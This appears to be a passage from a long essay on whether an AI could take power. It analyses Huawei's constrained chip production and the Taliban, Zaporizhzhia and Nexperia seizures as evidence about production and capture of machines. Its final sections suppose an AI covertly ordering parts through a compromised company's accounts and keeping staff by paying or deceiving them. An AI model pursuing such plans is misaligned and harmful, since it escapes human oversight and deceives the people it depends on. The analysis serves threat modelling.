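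The rest of the argument has held up better. Nuclear weapons can still kill far more people far sooner. FPVs fly only a few tens of kilometres, so an attacker would have to bring millions of them close to their victims in several regions without being stopped, and defenders would respond as the two armies have. Most of the drones in Ukraine also depend on human pilots, which limits how many can attack at once. Software is likely to remove that limit before the others. Powers mentions an agreement that gives British companies Ukrainian battlefield data for developing AI drone swarms, and an AI that could fly the drones itself would not need crews.

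## Huawei's AI chips under export controls: low yields and stockpiled parts

AI chips are among the hardest products to make in quantity, unlike drones, which are so easy to assemble that a rival who can buy the parts soon catches up. Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to stop China from buying the best AI chips or the machines that make them. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has kept producing its Ascend chips by accepting poor yields and weaker parts and by drawing on stockpiles. Its main rival, the American company Nvidia, can use the best chip factories in the world.

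### Fine patterns from older machines

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and export rules keep them out of China. SMIC, China's leading foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), uses older machines that print with 193-nanometre light. In one exposure, these can print parallel lines no closer than about 76 nanometres apart. A 7-nanometre chip needs some lines 40 nanometres apart or less, since "7-nanometre" is the name of a manufacturing generation and not a measurement.

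SMIC gets the finer lines by patterning the same layer repeatedly. In the simplest version, the plant prints every second line, etches it into the wafer, applies a fresh coating and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. The second exposure must line up with the first to within a few nanometres, or some lines will touch. Another method avoids this problem by printing widely spaced lines, coating their sides with a thin film and then removing the original lines. Each original line leaves two thin ones, and repeating the process leaves four. This method takes extra coating and etching, and further exposures to cut the lines to length.

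At every extra step, a stray particle, a bad etch or a misalignment can ruin a chip. If each step ruined 1% of the chips, 30 extra steps would reduce the number of working chips by about 26%. Repeated patterning also sends each wafer through the same machines several times, so a plant of a given size finishes fewer wafers.

These costs discourage an ordinary business more than a state-backed one. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis point out in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) that one older ASML machine, which China is still allowed to buy, can make 7-nanometre-class chips and probably finer ones if its owner can ignore or subsidise slow output and low yield. Epoch AI nevertheless expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade.

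The chips are also less advanced. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that a teardown of a Huawei phone processor found that density had improved but a large gap in efficiency remained.

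SMIC does not publish its yields. Patel and colleagues call them poor and attribute this to the immature process, the export controls and the large size of the Ascend's dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer). Phone processors are much smaller, and in 2025 SMIC gave them most of its advanced capacity because they made better business sense.

### Smaller dies and weaker versions

Huawei has made its dies smaller. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, joins two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason, because TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

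The formula *Y* = exp(−*D*·*A*) gives a rough estimate of the benefit, with yield *Y* falling as defect density *D* or die area *A* increases. If SMIC's wafers have 0.2 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure twice the one used earlier for Nvidia's H100, the larger die has a yield of exp(−0.2 × 6.65), or 26%, and the smaller one exp(−0.2 × 4), or 45%.

| | 665 mm² die | 400 mm² die |
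|---|---|---|
| Dies on a 300 mm wafer, ignoring its edges | 106 | 177 |
| Yield | 26% | 45% |
| Good dies | 28 | 79 |
| Two-die chips | 14 | 40 |
| Working silicon | 187 cm² | 318 cm² |

Each wafer yields almost three times as many working chips, but each chip has 40% less computing silicon, so the working silicon per wafer rises by 70%. If defects cluster heavily, as in the earlier correction with *a* = 1, the yields are 43% for the larger chip and 56% for the smaller one, and the gain is only about 30%.

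Huawei also uses parts that fall short of their specification. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) explains that only a fraction of its dies and memory reach the intended performance. The rest have defects, are too slow or use too much power. Huawei sorts both dies and memory into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, whereas Nvidia sorts only its processors this way. This raises Huawei's yield because more chips count as working, but customers get chips with different numbers of cores under the same name.

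Even a very low yield need not limit Huawei's output. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which need 2.14 million dies, or about 27,000 wafers at 79 good dies per wafer. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month, so SMIC would need about two weeks to make the year's supply of these dies. At a yield of 10%, it would need about two months.

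However, Huawei has to share SMIC's capacity with other chipmakers. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that SMIC would soon stop being the bottleneck for Ascend chips. In July 2026, Liang and Li still described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design on China's attempt to replace Nvidia (*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Both could be right if Huawei gets enough wafers and smaller firms have to wait.

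The shortage has been good for SMIC. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter, nearly tripled its net profit and told customers to expect higher prices. Low yield usually hurts a firm because competitors can undercut it. American sanctions have shut SMIC's strongest competitors out of much of the Chinese market, so customers who need advanced chips have to cover the cost of its defective ones.

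### The stockpiles

While SMIC was learning, Huawei relied heavily on parts from abroad. Since 2020, American rules have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei, but Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC's 7-nanometre wafers through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues calculate that Huawei received more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way, in violation of the controls. Each 910C chip uses two dies, so this was enough for about 1.45 million chips.

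An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies placed next to the processor and connected to it by thousands of tiny wires. Only three companies make HBM in very large quantities: Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced controls on selling it to China and required full compliance by 31 December. Chinese buyers had expected the controls for months and, by Patel and colleagues' count, built up about 13 million stacks, of which Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly. Seven million of those arrived in the month between the announcement and the deadline.

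Thirteen million HBM stacks are enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. With these stocks, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and was on course for 805,000 in 2025, although SMIC was still ramping up production and China made almost no HBM. Chinese firms also stockpiled machinery. Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls six months late or not at all, which gave the firms time to order years' worth of equipment.

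When parts are limited, failures late in production are especially wasteful. Huawei could buy more wafers to replace bad dies, but it could not easily replace the stockpiled memory lost when packaging, the step that joins the dies to the memory, failed. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei obtained 80% of the stockpiled memory, or about 166 million gigabytes, and that 80% of chips survive packaging. By the end of 2025, Huawei had put about 97 million gigabytes into finished chips, which would have used up about 122 million gigabytes after packaging losses. The remainder was enough for another 280,000 910Cs, compared with 540,000 if every package had worked.

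### Where the memory came from in 2026

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025. They forecast that China's main memory maker, CXMT, would produce about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs if Huawei had no other HBM. Huawei could have made more than five million if it had enough memory for all of SMIC's dies.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will in fact make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

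| Source of memory | Chip | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 |

The estimate for Chinese HBM is close to SemiAnalysis's, although the two estimates cover different chips. SemiAnalysis was therefore roughly right about domestic supply, but Huawei found other memory for more than a million chips. The number of 950PRs comes from a press report on Huawei's plans. The smuggling estimate is much weaker. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual rises in two Samsung distributors' revenue and calls it highly speculative.

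Half of the chips use slower memory, which CXMT already makes in large quantities for other devices. Huawei made this memory useful by dividing the work between two chips, although Patel and colleagues had judged it unsuitable for leading models and large-scale use. When an AI model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of calculation for each byte it reads from memory. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, rereading much of its memory for each one. Huawei designed the 950PR, which uses the slower memory, for the first stage and reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles the second.

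The 950PR can read 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, and the 950DT can read 4. If a model had to read 100 gigabytes for every new token, the 950PR could generate at most 16 tokens a second for a single user and the 950DT 40. Serving many users together spreads each read across them, but the 950PR is still at a disadvantage. It is poorly suited to generating answers, though reasonable for processing prompts.

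Sources disagree about whether the 950PR uses HBM. Epoch AI infers that it does not, because the memory's bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows it too far from the processor. Shan and Patel, who tested one of the chips, say it has 128 gigabytes of HBM. If they are right, either China makes more HBM than Epoch AI thinks or Huawei has obtained more from abroad.

Prices suggest that good memory is very scarce. Huawei raised the price of a 950DT card by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Two months later, a broker in Shenzhen put the price of one unit of advanced HBM at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier, according to an investigation by The Information described in Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026). A 950DT with 96 gigabytes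 needs four stacks, so its memory alone would cost about $16,000 at that price.

The smugglers' method wastes both processors and memory. One smuggler's design firm makes processors too weak for any data centre. Packaging companies outside China attach Korean HBM to these processors, because whether the export rules restrict a package depends on how powerful its processor is. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops heat them until the solder softens, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp. The Information relied on anonymous dealers and gave no quantities, so its account is better evidence of how the trade works than of its size.

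### Less than 4% of Nvidia's output

To compare the two companies, Epoch AI converts each one's output into the number of H100s that could do the same number of calculations per second.

| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Average power per chip, in H100s | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Total, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is less than a sixth as fast. Its chips therefore add up to just under 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% anywhere in Epoch AI's range. These figures use theoretical speeds, and Huawei probably does worse in practice because its less mature software leaves more of each chip idle.

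Huawei's 910Cs, which draw on the stockpile, make up 29% of its chips but supply almost 40% of the total computing power. By Epoch AI's measure, an Ascend 950 is worth about half an H100, so the 1.07 million 950s equal about 540,000 H100s. The 910Cs equal another 340,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. Huawei could then stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028 using only Chinese HBM.

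Huawei partly compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips with very fast connections, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and a system planned for the end of 2026 will link 8,192. Ukraine similarly uses large numbers of crude drones, but AI chips working on one task have to exchange data constantly. In the larger system, data between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Many weak chips together therefore get less done than their total speed suggests, unless the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

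Higher prices have also removed one of Huawei's advantages. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the two chips have the same memory bandwidth per dollar. With the 950DT at $37,000, the B300 provides nearly twice as much bandwidth and more than six times as much computing power per dollar.

### What Chinese developers do with the chips

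Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Huawei's chips now do it on a commercial scale. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses the Ascend 950 to serve its V4.1 Flash model. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over two hours of operation, the system generated about 138 tokens a second for each request. The prompts averaged 98,000 tokens, but most of their content was already cached, which greatly reduced the work. The same code also runs on Nvidia's chips, so DeepSeek has not given them up.

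DeepSeek has also reportedly ordered 160,000 950DTs for a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026). That is half the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for the year. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or even 2027.

Training on Huawei's chips has been harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot trained mainly on Nvidia's chips and would probably continue to do so. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained its Seed models on rented computers in the United States. Renting lets a Chinese company use chips it cannot import, but the computers' owner can cut off access.

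Since then, Chinese developers have trained several large models without Nvidia:

- The delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on Huawei's chips. Udinmwen (2026), in *LongCat-2.0 outperformed Gemini 3.1 Pro on several coding benchmarks*, compares it with a leading Google model.
- China Telecom trained a model with 285 billion parameters on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, after redesigning it to suit them, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips*.

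Feng (2026) reports in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that a team including Huawei used at least 1,000 910Cs to post-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions after it has learned from a huge body of text. The team adjusted every part of the model but did not have to repeat the much larger first phase of training. Shen (2026) finds in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that a growing number of Chinese developers are trying to move earlier phases to domestic chips too.

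LongCat-2.0 is good evidence that a developer can train a very large model on crude chips, but one successful model doesn't require many of them. By Epoch AI's conversion, China Telecom's 8,192 chips were equivalent to about 6,500 H100s, which is what Nvidia produces in two and a half hours. A country that wants to train many such models, test new ideas and serve hundreds of millions of users needs far more chips.

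Developers are still short of computing power. In December 2026 Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese company MiniMax, gave its new M4 model 50 points out of 100 and said that limited computing power had been the biggest constraint. Chi and Xu (2026), in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*, report that MiniMax responded by redesigning the whole system, and that Yan credits the redesign with making the model 55 times as efficient as it had been two months earlier. Better software can make up for a lot of missing hardware, but Nvidia's customers can copy most of these improvements.

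### Two years to adapt

The stockpiles kept Huawei's production growing for about two years after the memory controls began. They also gave its suppliers time to learn. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT's monthly capacity for HBM will grow from 5,000 wafers at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Without the stockpiles, Huawei would have had very few chips to sell in 2025, and Chinese developers would have had less reason to write software for them. The chips it sold will keep working after the stockpiles run out.

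*China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei expects its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Huawei will also present its own HBM design in February. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the design has twice as many data connections as the current standard. But designing memory is easier than making it in quantity. The Information reports that Huawei has told customers the 960DT will largely use Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some customers to find that memory themselves.

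None of this has brought Huawei close to parity with Nvidia, partly because Nvidia keeps improving. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. Under an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory chips, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, at most 18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

Low yield also makes it harder for Huawei to catch up by stacking Ascend dies vertically, which it plans to do from 2030. Stacking would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Epoch AI illustrates the difficulty with a phone die of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. At the same defect density, a die of 800 square millimetres has a yield of 12%. If a stack works only when both its dies do, about half of the phone stacks work but only about 1% of the large ones. Stacking could therefore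 be impractical at yields that Huawei can tolerate in today's chips.

How much this matters to an AI seeking power depends on whether it has to outproduce a rival. If it does, Huawei's experience supports the mass-production view, because a company with state support, a protected market and more than a million chips a year still has less than 4% of the leader's output. An AI that needs only enough computers to run on would need far fewer chips. Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, starts with 2,000 graphics processors, and Huawei's factories produce the equivalent of 2,000 H100s in less than a day.

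Huawei also faced fairly gentle opposition. It had months of warning before the export controls on memory, a final month in which to buy seven million stacks, and suppliers who wanted to sell, and nobody attacked its factories. An AI that had openly turned against people could not count on any of these advantages.

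## Seized weapons and factories: what the new owner could use

Huawei had to buy or make everything that went into its chips. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to avoid much of that work by taking over machines that people already built. Three recent seizures suggest what a new owner gets this way. In 2021 the Taliban captured the weapons of an army that the United States had equipped. In 2022 Russia captured Europe's largest nuclear power plant, at Zaporizhzhia in Ukraine. In 2025 the Dutch government took away much of a Chinese company's control over the chipmaker Nexperia.

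Taking control of a machine can mean possessing it, operating it or resupplying it. Possession means holding the machine and being able to keep others away from it. Operation also requires skilled people, electricity and other inputs. Resupply means being able to keep replacing the parts, fuel and materials that the machine uses up. Soldiers can take possession in a day, but operation usually depends on the old staff, and resupply depends on outside firms and governments, which may refuse to deal with the new owner.

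### The Taliban's captured weapons

By 2021 the United States had spent $89 billion training and equipping Afghanistan's security forces, according to SIGAR (2021), the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. When those forces collapsed that August, they held American-funded equipment worth about $7.1 billion, or 8% of that spending. Much of the rest had gone on wages, training and fuel, which nobody could capture, or on equipment the Afghans had already lost or worn out.

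Ground vehicles accounted for $4.1 billion of the equipment and aircraft for $923 million, according to the Pentagon figures in Breaking Defense's *In Afghanistan $7.1B in planes, trucks, weapons seized by Taliban since withdrawal* (2022). The Taliban probably got somewhat less than the total. According to Moore's *US left $7B in weapons, equipment behind*, it counts what the Afghan government held when it fell, and much of this, though not necessarily all, reached the Taliban. Inspectors could not go and check, so SIGAR relied on the Pentagon's estimate in its final report, quoted in Fox News' *Analyst highlights warning signs, threat posed from Afghanistan evacuation*.

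Taliban fighters could use the rifles and most of the vehicles at once, since they already knew how to shoot and drive. American-supplied weapons, equipment and buildings now form the backbone of the Taliban's security forces, according to a SIGAR finding reported by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The United States had bought more than 427,000 weapons for the Afghan forces. UN monitors and a Washington Post investigation found that some have since reached the Pakistani Taliban, a separate group that attacks targets inside Pakistan. Those weapons probably still work, since the group would have little use for them otherwise.

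The aircraft were much harder to use. The United States had bought 162 for the Afghan forces, and the Pentagon counted at least 78 in the country after the withdrawal, according to the Washington Examiner's *US left behind more than $7 billion of military equipment*. Afghan pilots had flown dozens of others to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan, and American troops disabled some of the remaining aircraft before leaving. The old owners made a special effort to keep the most valuable machines from the Taliban, and they had enough warning to do so.

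Even the Afghan government had struggled to keep its aircraft flying. WHYY's *Watchdog warned months before U.S. pullout Afghanistan's air force would collapse* describes an initially secret SIGAR report on the $8.5 billion the United States spent on the air force and its elite wing between 2010 and 2019. SIGAR warned against withdrawing the hundreds of American contractors who maintained the fleet, but the United States withdrew them anyway. Ata Mohammed Noor, a warlord allied with the government, complained that most of the planes could not fly and had run out of ammunition.

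The Taliban later got some of the aircraft working, according to John Sopko, then head of SIGAR, whom Ware cites in *Taliban has learned to use some US helicopters, planes left in Afghanistan*. An owner with no supplier can keep part of a fleet flying by stripping the rest for parts. If all 78 aircraft were of one type, and each one in service used up the parts of one grounded aircraft every year, the Taliban could fly ten of them for nearly seven years, or 30 for about a year and a half. The real fleet included several types and some wrecks, so it would not last as long. But a captured fleet can last for years if its owner seldom flies it, and the Taliban had little need to fly theirs because the war was over.

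Simple weapons seem to have lasted better than complex ones, though nobody has been able to measure the difference. A rifle needs cleaning and ammunition, which many countries make, while a helicopter needs trained mechanics and a steady supply of parts from its manufacturer.

The weapons the Taliban captured probably did more to keep them in power than to put them there. The Taliban took much of the equipment as the Afghan army dissolved, and they had beaten that army while it was better armed. This supports the view that seizing power doesn't require efficient, high-yield production, but it also suggests that soldiers' loyalty mattered more than their equipment.

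### The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant

Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant in early March 2022. Its six reactors can generate 5.7 gigawatts, and its Ukrainian staff kept the plant running under occupation for six months. It stopped generating on 11 September 2022, according to Interfax (2026), and has supplied no electricity since. All six reactors are in cold shutdown, which means the chain reaction has stopped and the cooling water is below its boiling point.

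Russia has put the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant into a state enterprise, and its nuclear corporation, Rosatom, manages it. Ukraine and the UN's International Atomic Energy Agency do not accept Russia's claim to own the plant. Russia's regulator licensed the first reactor to operate in December 2025. It gave the second a ten-year licence early in 2026, and Rosatom planned to apply for the remaining licences by the end of that year, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator issues operating licence for second Zaporizhzhia unit*. Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, said the goal was still to prepare every reactor to generate power.

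Russia was unusually well placed to run this plant. The reactors are of a Soviet design that Rosatom still builds, so Russia has experts, manuals and a source of parts. The IAEA keeps inspectors at the site, and its *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025) confirms that supplies come from Russia. Even so, a slow search for certain spare parts delayed maintenance on the emergency generators, and general maintenance was less thorough than at a normal plant.

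The occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant has lost many of its experienced operators. Before the war it had 159 licensed specialists, the only people allowed to operate the reactors directly, and 22 remained in April 2026, according to Kyiv Independent's *Loss of specialists at occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant 'not a major issue'* (2026). Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that ran the plant, considers this far too few, but the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, called the staffing adequate for a plant in cold shutdown. In the summer of 2025, IAEA inspectors saw at least three authorised people for each of the six control rooms, or at least 18 in all. Twenty-two specialists could not cover that many posts day and night, so Russia has probably authorised operators whom Ukraine does not count.

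The occupiers kept some staff by force. Energoatom says employees were physically pressured to sign contracts with Rosatom, and the Ukrainian organisation Truth Hounds has documented at least 78 power-plant workers whom Russia detained and abused. One employee who refused to cooperate died after a beating in a police station. The plant told inspectors it struggled to recruit new people so close to the front line.

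But more operators would not be enough to restart the reactors, because the plant also lacks water. It used to draw on the Kakhovka reservoir, which drained when the dam broke in June 2023. Thirteen wells now supply up to 300 cubic metres an hour, enough for six reactors in cold shutdown. Likhachev said in June 2025 that Rosatom had begun building a floating pumping station that would supply up to 80,000 cubic metres an hour, so that the reactors could run at full power. That same month the plant told inspectors that it had not chosen an exact site for its new pumping station and expected to build it only after the war.

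Electricity is the more urgent problem, because pumps must keep cooling the fuel. By the summer of 2025, only one of the plant's ten outside power lines worked, and the plant had lost all outside power nine times. According to an IAEA statement on ReliefWeb, the main line has been down since 24 March 2026, which left the plant with a single backup line. The backup line also failed on 25 November 2026, reportedly because of military activity. This was the plant's 28th complete loss of outside power, and 19 of them happened in less than a year and a half, after nine in more than three years.

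Four diesel generators started automatically. The operators soon stopped two of them and turned off the heating to save fuel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) cites the IAEA's estimate that the diesel would run two generators for more than ten days. With four running, it would have lasted about half as long. The outage lasted almost eleven days. It ended on 5 December, after Russia and Ukraine agreed to a local ceasefire so that crews could repair the line on the Ukrainian-held northern side of the Dnipro. This was the ninth such ceasefire, according to World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026), and the IAEA was still negotiating with both sides over diesel deliveries.

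Russia therefore firmly holds the plant but needs its enemy's cooperation to keep the fuel cool. Plant staff told inspectors in 2025 that one of the switchyards could take power from the Russian grid, yet the plant still had to use backup diesel generators in November 2026.

The war explains most of these difficulties. If the plant had been hundreds of kilometres behind the front, with its reservoir intact, Rosatom might well have restarted it. The case is better evidence of how armed opposition affects a captured plant than of how hard such a plant is to run in peacetime. Russia has also gained from just holding the plant, because Ukraine, which gets more than half of its electricity from nuclear power, has lost its largest plant. An AI might likewise seize a power station mainly to deprive others of it, in which case it would not need operators or spare parts.

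### Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap components such as transistors. A modern car contains hundreds of them. In September 2025 the Dutch government used a national security order to limit Wingtech's control. According to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026), the order barred Nexperia and its 30 subsidiaries from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year. There was no fighting over the factories, and it would be hard to design a seizure that disturbed them less.

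The company nevertheless split in two, because its production line crossed borders. Plants in Hamburg and Manchester make the wafers, and plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines cut them into chips, then package and test the chips. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments had come from one packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China. After the Dutch order, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and the Dutch headquarters stopped sending them wafers. The Chinese subsidiary began to run its plants independently. The split left headquarters without most of its packaging capacity and the Chinese plants without wafers, though they still had their machines and workers.

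Headquarters could not easily make up the loss elsewhere. If the other packaging plants handled at most 30% of shipments, they would have had to more than triple their output to replace Dongguan's.

The shortage affected carmakers within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico in October 2025 because it could not get enough chips. The chips cost very little, but carmakers could not switch suppliers quickly because they have to test and approve a replacement before using it. China soon allowed exports for civilian use again, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the company remained divided.

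The Chinese side has since found other wafers. It began looking in the last quarter of 2025, and by the end of March 2026 it was working with Chinese manufacturers on 12-inch wafers, which carry 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as the usual eight-inch ones. In July and August the larger wafers reached "risk production", in which a plant makes chips for sale before it has finished proving the process. Nexperia China has also cut some of its prices. Its head told Yicai Global that the Dongguan plant was gradually recovering, and expected the three main product lines to have entirely Chinese supply chains by the end of the year.

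This account comes from an executive with good reason to present the recovery as a success, and other industry sources told Yicai Global that competitors had probably taken some of the company's customers. Still, the Chinese side plausibly replaced a missing stage of production in about ten months. It kept its workforce and packaging plants, it made some of the simplest chips on the market, and China has many other wafer makers. A firm that needed advanced memory or the newest processors would have had far fewer suppliers to choose from.

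Nexperia's headquarters is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). It argues that they disrupted its business by setting up a competing supply chain in China, so the recovery Nexperia China describes is part of the harm headquarters alleges. In November 2026 an Amsterdam court placed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026). A Chinese court has frozen $318 million of Nexperia's assets, though the company says its daily operations are unaffected (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*). Each side can enforce its court orders only where local police and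 managers will obey them.

### If the new owner is an AI

| Seized property | Possession | Operation | Resupply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taliban's rifles and vehicles | Most of them | At once | Easy for rifles, harder for vehicles |
| Taliban's aircraft | At least 78, some disabled | Some of them, later | No American contractors or parts |
| Zaporizhzhia plant | Complete | Six months of generation, then none | Parts from Russia, electricity from Ukrainian-held territory |
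| Nexperia's headquarters | European wafer plants, some packaging in Asia | Yes | Cut off from its Chinese packaging plants |
| Nexperia China | Two packaging plants | Partly, while wafers were short | New wafers after about ten months |

An AI could supply some of what these owners lacked. In Afghanistan, the American contractors provided both expertise and parts. An AI might have replaced much of the expertise by guiding less experienced mechanics through each repair, as the AI in *AI 2027* guides its human workers. But the mechanics still couldn't have replaced a rotor blade if nobody would sell them a new one.

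Better expertise would have helped less in the other two cases. Rosatom already knew how to run the reactors at Zaporizhzhia, but the plant needed water, safe power lines and an end to the fighting. At Nexperia, an AI might have found a new wafer supplier sooner and sped up the testing, perhaps by months, but the wafers would still have had to pass through a plant that somebody else owned.

An AI might also break into an organisation's computers. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards disabled compromised the institute's hardest simulated company network. Such access could let an AI read plans, change instructions or halt a production line, but it would not supply parts, physical labour or cooperating staff. Workers who discovered the intruder could disconnect the machines and run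 them manually, or refuse to run them at all. An intruder in the Dutch headquarters' network would have had no more control over the Dongguan plant than headquarters did.

However, access to a company's network could help an AI resupply while nobody suspected anything. The AI could order parts in the company's name and pay for them from the company's accounts, and nobody would impose an embargo in response to a takeover they hadn't noticed. In all three seizures, everyone knew who had taken over, and governments and firms decided how to deal with the new owner on that basis.

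The best reply on behalf of the low-production view is that an AI would not have to replace a factory's workers if it could keep them at work by paying them, deceiving them or managing them well. Most employees of a large company never meet its owners. They follow a manager's instructions and expect to be paid. If an AI controlled the company through a human director, the staff might not notice any change, and suppliers would keep delivering.

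How people behaved under human owners gives some support to the idea that workers would stay on under an AI. Zaporizhzhia's staff kept the reactors generating for six months with enemy soldiers on the site. Nexperia China kept its plants and workforce through an ownership dispute. If people will work in those conditions, an AI that paid on time and threatened nobody should find it easier to keep them.

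The loss of specialists at Zaporizhzhia also suggests that force is a poor way to keep skilled staff. The number of specialists fell from 159 to 22 in about four years, or almost 40% a year. If the plant had lost 10% a year, as a more ordinary employer might, it would still have had about 100 without hiring anyone. An AI that relied on pay and deception might therefore have many years before a shortage of skilled staff became serious, and could train replacements in the meantime.

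This reply is convincing if the AI wants a factory to keep making its usual product. It is weaker if the AI has to convert the plant to make something else, since the staff would have to learn new work and might ask what it was for. The reply also depends on the workers either not knowing what the AI is doing or agreeing to it. Once an AI had openly attacked people, many workers would leave or sabotage the plant, and those who stayed could not make up for suppliers who had stopped delivering.

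How much this matters depends on how long the AI needs the machines. In a coup using robots already in service, a few days of operation might be enough, and the AI could manage with the fuel and ammunition on hand. To hold power for years, it would also need resupply, which loyal staff cannot provide by themselves. Nexperia's Dongguan plant had workers, machines and a willing management throughout the dispute, but it could not return to normal production until someone supplied it with wafers.

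## How long AI could run on machines that already exist

Nexperia's Chinese plants replaced their missing wafers in about ten months because other Chinese factories could make them. An AI that had killed everyone would have no suppliers, so it would have to run on the machines people left behind and learn to make new ones before those wore out.

### Ten years or fifty

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) tests for self-sufficiency by asking whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair the power grid and their own buildings, mine quartz, refine it into silicon and turn the silicon into chips. Cotra explains in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that the answer depends on both what AI can do and where companies have put it to work. An AI might know how to run a power station, but if humans were still running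 every station when they died, it would have to build and deploy robots before the grid failed.

Cotra works at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She thinks AI will more likely than not pass this test within ten years, and might within five. In 2026 she debated the question in Asterisk with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee's median forecast is 50 years, with less than a 10% chance that AI passes within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never does.

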